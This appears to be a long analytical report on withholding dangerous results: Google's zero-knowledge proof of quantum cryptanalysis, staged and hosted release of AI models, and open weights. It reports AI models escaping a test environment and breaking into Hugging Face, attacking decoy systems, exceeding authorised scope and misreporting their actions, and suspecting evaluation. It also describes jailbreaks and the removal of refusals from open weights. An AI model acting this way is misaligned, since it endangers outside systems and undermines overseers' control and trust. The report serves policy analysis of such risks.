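Google argued that defenders needed to know how many computing resources an attack would require, but did not need the circuits. Replacing vulnerable cryptography takes years, and people who think an attack requires too many resources may put the work off. Publishing the circuits would show attackers how to carry out the attack. A claim without evidence could also do harm, because the value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*,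 Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that Google had discussed the matter with the U.S. government, and they urged other research teams to do the same.

Babbush and colleagues compared their decision to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which flaws that are hard to fix can justify longer embargoes. Elliptic-curve cryptography is hard to replace. But Google's own Project Zero tells software makers the date on which it will publish, and the comparison does not establish when Google should release the circuits.

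### How the proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Readers can check the proof but cannot tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

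Google's program took a secret circuit as its input. The circuit performs the most expensive part of Shor's algorithm, a single addition of two points on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. The program did four things:

1. It computed the circuit's SHA-256 hash and made it public, which committed Google to that circuit.
2. It fed the circuit's contents into a second hash function, which generated 9,024 random-looking test inputs.
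3. It simulated the circuit on every input and checked the answers.
4. It checked the circuit's size. The version with fewer qubits could use at most 1,175 of them and, on average, 2.7 million Toffoli gates.

An ordinary computer can run these tests because the team used only operations that are easy to simulate. Since the inputs depend on the circuit, Google could not pick inputs that a faulty circuit happened to get right. Software called SP1 then turned the record of the run into a short proof that anyone can check. Google hashed the circuit files without adding random characters, which was reasonable because nobody could guess a list of up to 17 million operations.

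The announced resource estimates follow from the tested ones. A full attack needs 28 point additions, and each uses another 196,608 Toffoli gates to look up points in a table. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, which is within the announced 90 million. Specialists could check this step because it uses published methods.

The proof revealed a little about the design, including that it processes the secret number in blocks instead of one bit at a time. Babbush and colleagues thought this would not surprise an expert. They also noted that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge such a proof.

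### What 9,024 tests can rule out

A circuit can pass 9,024 tests and still give wrong answers on other inputs. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors, so the team set out to show only that each circuit is correct on at least 99 per cent of inputs. A circuit that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs would pass every test with probability 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰, which is so small that nobody could expect such a circuit to pass, however many they tried.

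Smaller error rates are much harder to exclude. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs passes with probability 0.999⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 8,300. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* that adding operations that have no effect changes a circuit's hash, and therefore its tests, but not its arithmetic. A dishonest prover could test many such versions in private and publish only the one that passed.

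The chance that at least one version passes is about 11 per cent with 1,000 versions and about 70 per cent with 10,000. The search would take fairly little effort, because the prover can stop testing a bad version once it fails, which happens after about 1,000 tests on average.

This does not undermine Google's claim, since a circuit that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs still meets the 99 per cent standard. But it matters for anyone who wants to use the same method for a result that needs greater accuracy. Running about 90,000 tests would make a circuit with a 0.1 per cent error rate as unlikely to pass as one with a 1 per cent error rate was in Google's proof. The prover could also publish the hash first, then generate the tests from the hash and a number nobody could have known beforehand, such as the next day's lottery draw. This would allow only one attempt per published hash.

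### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that passed Google's checks and appeared to show a better circuit than either of Google's. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. A specialist would not have believed the last figure, but a forgery with more plausible numbers might have looked like real progress.

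Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had exploited two bugs in the program that tested the circuits. The program did not check that every operation in the secret file was valid, and certain invalid codes made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output, so a circuit could erase a qubit, which real quantum gates can't do because they have to be reversible. Ryan could therefore build the point addition from ordinary computer logic. His circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates, and the program counted none of them.

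Google fixed the bugs, and on 15 April Babbush and colleagues posted a corrected version of the paper. Trail of Bits said the scientific claims were unaffected. But until the fix, readers could not tell from a valid proof whether somebody had improved a quantum circuit or tricked the testing program. Checking the mathematics of the proof would not have helped, because the mistake was in what the program accepted.

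Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with good instructions. Anyone who withholds a result this way should therefore publish the checking program and have outsiders attack it before announcing anything.

### Open circuits two months later

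On 1 June 2026, about two months after Google's paper, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, on being the first to match the hidden circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described a design with about 1.5 per cent more qubits and slightly fewer Toffoli gates than Google's, and Schrottenloher released the code. Gidney wrote that some details differed from Google's but the main ideas were the same.

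Four months before the March announcement, Google's team had already published the most important clue, a way to save space when multiplying numbers on a quantum computer, in a paper about a different algorithm. Multiplication is also the step that uses the most resources when adding points on an elliptic curve. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could put the two papers together and did not expect the secret to last the year.

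Schrottenloher built on that technique. Point addition requires dividing one number by another in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. Earlier circuits did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which reduces a pair of numbers by subtracting and halving, while also keeping track of several other large numbers. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs the reduction and records only which steps it took, then replays those steps on the numbers it needs to multiply or divide. Because the work is split in two, the circuit needs fewer qubits at once.

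Others soon improved on the open design. Gidney reported that people were setting up a public challenge as a direct result of Google's paper. One such contest, ECDSA.Fail, attracted more than 100 participants in its first eight weeks, many working with AI agents, and promoted over 400 submissions. The organisers adopted Google's scheme of 9,024 tests, and participants took up the record-and-replay method after Schrottenloher published it. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and, with Long and colleagues, the contest paper.

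| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No, only the proof |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No, only the proof |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, repaired version | 1,419 | 1.4 million | Yes |

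Long and colleagues caution against strictly ranking the circuits, because the groups counted resources and ran tests differently. They fixed the designs in their main study before generating 100,000 fresh inputs, so nobody could search for favourable tests. They detected no failures in their repaired version on another 100,000 inputs, although they know of particular inputs that break some of its shortcuts. Readers can examine those weaknesses because the design is public, whereas for Google's circuits they have only the overall test result.

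### Gidney's case for publishing

Gidney enjoyed the experiment but now thinks "we should just publish openly". He expects techniques will rarely stay secret for long, because researchers use the same parts in many circuits. To keep this technique secret, Google would also have had to withhold its paper on multiplication, which had nothing to do with breaking codes.

Announcing a secret also attracts people to the problem. Because quantum computing is a small field, Gidney thinks wide publicity could increase the number of people working on a question a hundredfold. They would also know from the start that an answer exists, which Norbert Wiener considered the most valuable thing to learn about the atomic bomb. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals and governments would also learn from a proof whom to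 threaten for the details. This would matter most once there were quantum computers that could use those details.

These objections apply to any believable announcement of a secret, but a proof makes the first two worse because rivals know the claim is not a bluff. Google's experience is not a fair test of every such secret, since the main technique was already in print, but Gidney's conclusion is convincing for this case. Google's own target for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography is 2029, so the secret would have had to last about three years to cover even Google's move. It lasted two months, and no attacker had a machine that could run the circuits during that time.

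A zero-knowledge proof is better suited to a secret that needs to last only a few weeks. Someone who finds a serious software flaw could use one to convince users that the flaw is real while the maintainer finishes the fix. Babbush and colleagues note that other researchers had already used publicly known flaws to show that such proofs are feasible. The finder would still have to publish the details afterwards because, as Trail of Bits points out, defenders rely on them too.

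## Releasing an AI model in stages through hosted access

AI developers often want customers to be able to use a model without getting its weights or its most dangerous abilities. Since 2020 they have mostly done this by running the model on their own servers and widening access in steps. Hosted access lets people use the model, whereas a zero-knowledge proof only shows that a secret result exists. In the first well-known staged release, the developer published the weights instead of hosting the model, releasing one model size at a time.

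### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in a plausible style, and published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. The smallest version had 124 million weights. OpenAI released the version with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

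*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI and outside partners studied what each size of GPT-2 could do between releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to release the largest version because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million one. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

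In June 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained a copy and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, publicly released their own copy with 1.5 billion weights, which they had made using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI withheld its largest version for more than two months after that.

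Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University mocked the alarm in a blog post called *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Others complained that academics could not check OpenAI's claims without the model. The critics were largely right about GPT-2, which is far weaker than the chatbots people now use for free. But the Cornell survey was a sensible way to decide on a release, since it measured how much the next stage would add to the danger.

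### What a server adds

Once OpenAI had published a version of GPT-2, it could no longer control it. In June 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through its own servers. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. The developer limits what people can do with an AI system and prevents them from getting around the limits by altering or copying it.

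Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 study, ranked six options from closed to open in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access for customers' own programs, downloadable weights and fully open. Hosted access and access for customers' own programs both keep the weights on the developer's servers. Staged release fits awkwardly as a point on this scale because it is a way of moving along it.

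Besides monitoring requests and withdrawing access, the developer can vet users in advance and set different limits for different users, so the stages no longer need separate models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) uses the two names for one model with two levels of safeguards. But the limits help only if the developer knows who is using the model and notices what they do with it.

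### Who received Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to 11 named outside partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* lists the NSA among the early users.

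Anthropic chose these organisations itself. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software and in open-source software, and to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic published the first results after 45 days. It reported that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and that together they had found more than ten thousand. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier using an older Claude model. By July the partners' total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security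 teams*. That count comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

### The leak on launch day

People outside the programme were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They were a handful of people in a private chat group on Discord, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. Bloomberg reported that they had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and could still reach it about two weeks later.

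The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the unauthorized users had access to the model before CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if 3,000 people each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the leak.

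The group could use the model but did not have the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But the two weeks are hard to excuse, because a company that monitors a few dozen approved organisations should notice unapproved users sooner.

### How access widened

Anthropic first tried to add about 70 organisations in April, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

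On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 partners, more than twice the number that officials had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) credits several weeks of work with partners, the security industry and the US government, but does not explain what had changed. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Outsiders cannot check the selection because, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted, Anthropic did not identify the partners or their countries.

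Anthropic gave two main reasons for this step. The partners' results showed that the model helped defenders, and the company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. These are good reasons to hurry, but they are not evidence that 150 more organisations could prevent unauthorised access, which was the obvious concern after April.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It had also explained that the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. This used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but sent requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes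 the arrangement. Anthropic seems to have been able to release Fable 5 so soon because it gave up some precision and blocked a good deal of legitimate security work too.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with most cyber work blocked | The public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
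| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 inside a scanning tool | Business customers |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1, in three tiers | Security teams that pass checks |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public and verified users respectively |
| 30 November | Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service | Verified American public-sector defenders |

### Three days on the market

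On 12 June, Anthropic received a government export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not specify the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found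 a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities.

Anthropic argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general rule, no developer could release anything new. That objection is reasonable if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, but the only source for that account is Anthropic, which wanted to keep selling the model. By August, Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as broadly available. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, and that a government can force a withdrawal even when the developer disagrees.

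### Patches without prompts

In August, Anthropic began offering some customers Claude Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. A company could have the model scan the company's own code and receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a patch cannot ask the model for an attack. A patch or flaw description can still help a skilled attacker work out an exploit, but the scanner is meant for a customer's own code.

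On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing scheme for vetted security professionals. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access is for organisations that may test systems such as power grids and flight controls. It has the fewest blocks, and Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. The original Glasswing members moved into this tier.

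Anthropic tested the lower limits with Claude Opus 5.5, making five attempts at each of ten challenges that required a multi-stage cyber operation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

| Access | Who may have it | Attempts blocked, out of 50 | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 | 4 |
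| Red Team | Organisations only | 0 | 34 |

The tiers clearly differ in practice, but the test cannot show whether Anthropic admits the right people. Preventing misuse at the Red Team level depends almost entirely on that, because the software blocked none of the attempts. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, adds that Defense members have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the codes that let a program sign in. This rule addresses the kind of weakness exposed in April, since a stolen key would let an outsider in without vetting.

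In November, Anthropic also loosened its limits for the public. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early use, and that the company said the safeguards were just as robust. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced the version for American public bodies.

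### Astra and the cyber tiers at OpenAI

OpenAI planned a general release of its model GPT-6 Astra from the start but withheld the strongest cyber functions, whereas Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public altogether. On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its own safety rules, and on 1 September it decided that Astra had.

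A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its model Astra for these abilities. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of exploit-writing, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

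A small group of testers received the advanced functions first. OpenAI planned to widen defensive use afterwards through a tier called Daybreak Blue. It reported that, for ordinary users, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because 8.5 per cent still got past the model and a determined attacker can try many times, OpenAI also monitors accounts and screens requests with separate software.

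Limiting who may use a model does not prevent it from causing harm during the developer's own tests. Over the summer, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then set up decoy targets to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none.

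In late September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for accurately reporting its actions to users (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical, to selected customers of a higher tier, Daybreak Red. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all approved Red customers received an older model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, immediately and were to get GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in one test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue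 refused all of them.

### Who checks the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI each evaluated their own model, decided that it was dangerous and chose who could have it. Critics objected to the same arrangement with GPT-2 in 2019, but the evidence of danger is now much better. Mozilla's engineers can reproduce a flaw in Firefox before they fix it. AISI, part of the British government, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks. CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with* also points to an assessment of Mythos by former senior American cyber officials.

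There is less outside evidence on how much the restrictions prevent. That depends on how much risk Mythos adds beyond other models, which two figures from November suggest was modest by then. When Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 per cent. An unnamed security firm reported that five in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were also found by at least one of the other leading models it tried. Both figures cover only finding flaws, and Mythos may have a larger lead in exploiting them.

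Three outside organisations tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release: AISI, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Such testing is getting harder, as Help Net Security reports that the new models suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. For GPT-6 Cyber, the industrial security company Dragos ran tests in a mock power plant and found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software. OpenAI then refined its safeguards. Because Dragos is OpenAI's partner, its judgement of the model is less useful than its testing.

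Nobody outside the companies is responsible for publicly approving each expansion of access. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be best suited to run such projects in the medium term. By October, the US government was helping to vet the top tier of access. That gives Anthropic a second opinion, but the government also has military and intelligence uses for the model.

### Warning and advertisement

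In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Less than five months later, OpenAI announced a model it considered too capable to offer in full to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic also benefited from scarcity. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that both companies were considering selling shares to the public.

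The patched flaws show that the warning had substance, even if it was also profitable. The companies reply that defenders need notice. OpenAI said it announced its August finding because the public and security researchers ought to know about it early. Rivals also learn from the notice what is achievable, as other countries did from Hiroshima, though it probably added little here because Anthropic already expected others to catch up within a year.

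The head start helps only if defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said that each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in Firefox. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had found roughly twice what Mythos 5.1 did, so a better model still finds flaws that months of earlier scanning missed.

### Firms on the list and firms off it

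The first partners included CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could build on Mythos Preview while competitors waited. Axios calls the AI companies a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because access to models now matters along with talent and data. The choice of first partners can be defended on safety grounds, since a flaw in Windows or the Linux kernel affects far more people than one in a small company's product, and each extra user makes a leak more likely. That defence is weaker when a security vendor uses the model to improve its own products.

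Anthropic has since addressed part of the objection. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can now apply for Defense Access, companies outside the verification programme can use the scanning tool, and a $35 million fund gives free use to groups that repair open-source software. Individuals still cannot apply for Red Team Access, however good their record.

Some researchers say that the limits on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch. Their complaint is strongest where such a model can already do what Blue refuses to do, because the refusal then stops only people who follow the rules. OpenAI could try its blocked tasks on the best open-weight models every few months and unblock any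 that those models can complete. Both companies could also tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, as IBBIS does.

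## Publishing model weights

The researchers who complained about Daybreak Blue compared it with models that no company can monitor or withdraw. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all the controls of hosted access at once. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests. Silicon UK quoted Sam Altman's explanation: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

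### The working object

A paper on training methods explains how to build a model, but readers still have to find the data, engineers and computing power, and they may spend millions of dollars on a training run that goes wrong. The weights are the product of a successful run. Inkling, a model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up a little under two terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the full version runs on 16 of Nvidia's H200 processors and a compressed version on eight. Few people own such machines, but cloud companies rent them out.

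MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that bomb designers could not put all their skill into words. A model's weights already contain the results of its engineers' skill, so someone who downloads them does not need to understand how the engineers made the model.

Safeguards offer little protection after a model's weights are published, because its refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of its behaviour and users can train the refusals away. Researchers have found that refusal in some models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity, which a user can suppress without retraining the model. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports on open models without refusals.

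People also trick hosted models into answering questions they are meant to refuse, as the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, acknowledged in a 2024 report on open weights. But someone who runs the weights privately can keep trying for months with nobody watching.

The developer cannot recall downloaded copies. It also cannot repair them, because people who want to misuse the model will keep the old version. The danger from the weights can grow after release as people write better tools for the model and hardware gets cheaper. It can also shrink if defenders fix the flaws that the model is good at finding.

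### What openness is good for

NTIA found that open weights let more organisations take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers, and allow people to use a model without sharing their data. Privacy matters to banks and hospitals, which can run the model on their own machines. Small developers can also build on each other's work. For example, Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the final phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Researchers also discovered how shallow models' refusals are by studying open weights.

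Defenders often have to write an attack to prove a flaw is real, and a hosted model may refuse to help. Mistral, a French AI company, reported that its Large 4 model solved 93 per cent of the hacking exercises in the Cybench test. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. The comparison probably overstates Mistral's advantage, because verified defenders can get versions of the closed models that refuse less.

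Neither a developer nor a government can switch off a model that runs on a customer's own machines. Customers had reason to care about this after June 2026, when a US directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

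Some of these benefits don't require publication. A developer could lend the weights to a university under an agreement, or install a model on a bank's own computers. But the developer would then have to choose which universities and banks got access, and small or foreign applicants would probably have a worse chance of being chosen. Scientists in countries with H5N1 outbreaks faced the same prospect in 2012.

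### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Developers usually defend an open release by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. This marginal risk varies by type of harm. Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, told Tech Brew (2024) that the evidence on voice cloning and similar scams had grown within a few months, but he was still unsure how well society's existing defences would cope.

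The comparison is sensible for a single decision. Withholding something that people already have is a cost to honest users and protects hardly anyone.

Judging each new model only by how much risk it adds to that of existing open models works badly over a long series of releases, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose evaluators score models out of 100 on how much help a poisoner could get from them, and consider a score of 60 dangerous. Every developer follows the rule that a new model may score at most five points more than the best open model. If the best open model now scores 30, six releases can bring the score to 60 without anyone breaking the rule.

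The rule also lets the least careful developer set the limit for everyone. Once one company has published a dangerous model, a similar one adds almost no marginal risk, so the rule allows other companies to publish theirs. They could fairly say that most of the harm came from the first release, but a second model may be cheaper to run, and people can switch to it if officials persuade hosting sites to remove the first.

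Developers can avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed. They could compare each new model with what people could do in a chosen year, and set an absolute limit that applies regardless of what their rivals have released.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI asked two questions about gpt-oss, the open model whose release it had postponed. The first was whether an adversary could train gpt-oss to reach the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety rules, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

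The usual practice had been to test how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which says little about what it can do once somebody has removed the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead attacked OpenAI's model themselves. They imagined an adversary with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward:

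1. They rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions. Some of these asked it to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises and blocked websites that gave away the answers.

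They then compared the altered model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

| The altered gpt-oss against | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Open models | Generally ahead, by about 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1 on outside tests | Not compared |

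SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run the outside tests. The biology training raised scores mainly because the model stopped refusing and learned to browse. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in procedures. The cybersecurity training achieved little, and in simulated computer networks neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints.

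OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High. OpenAI released the weights in early August 2025, less than a month after the postponement.

Attacking gpt-oss before releasing it was an improvement on counting refusals, but the resulting risk estimate is uncertain in both directions. The team did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so the estimate probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. It may also have understated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because the team used small training sets and simple tools and did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. After release, outsiders could repeat the experiment with other methods, but OpenAI could no longer withhold the weights in response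 to their findings.

The result also reflects the models of its time. Gpt-oss did badly at hacking largely because it gave up early, misjudged time limits and struggled with its tools. Those are general weaknesses in long tasks, which newer models handle much better. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. They also warned that open models could reach that level through a series of releases, with no single clear jump. Their own model's lead of a few points over DeepSeek is an example of such a small step.

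### Stages before weights

On 31 July 2026, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposed a more gradual way to reach open weights. It recommends choosing, at each step, the most open option supported by evidence about the model and about how well the people who would have to defend against it have prepared.

| Kind of access | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Vetted defenders | Finding and fixing weaknesses early |
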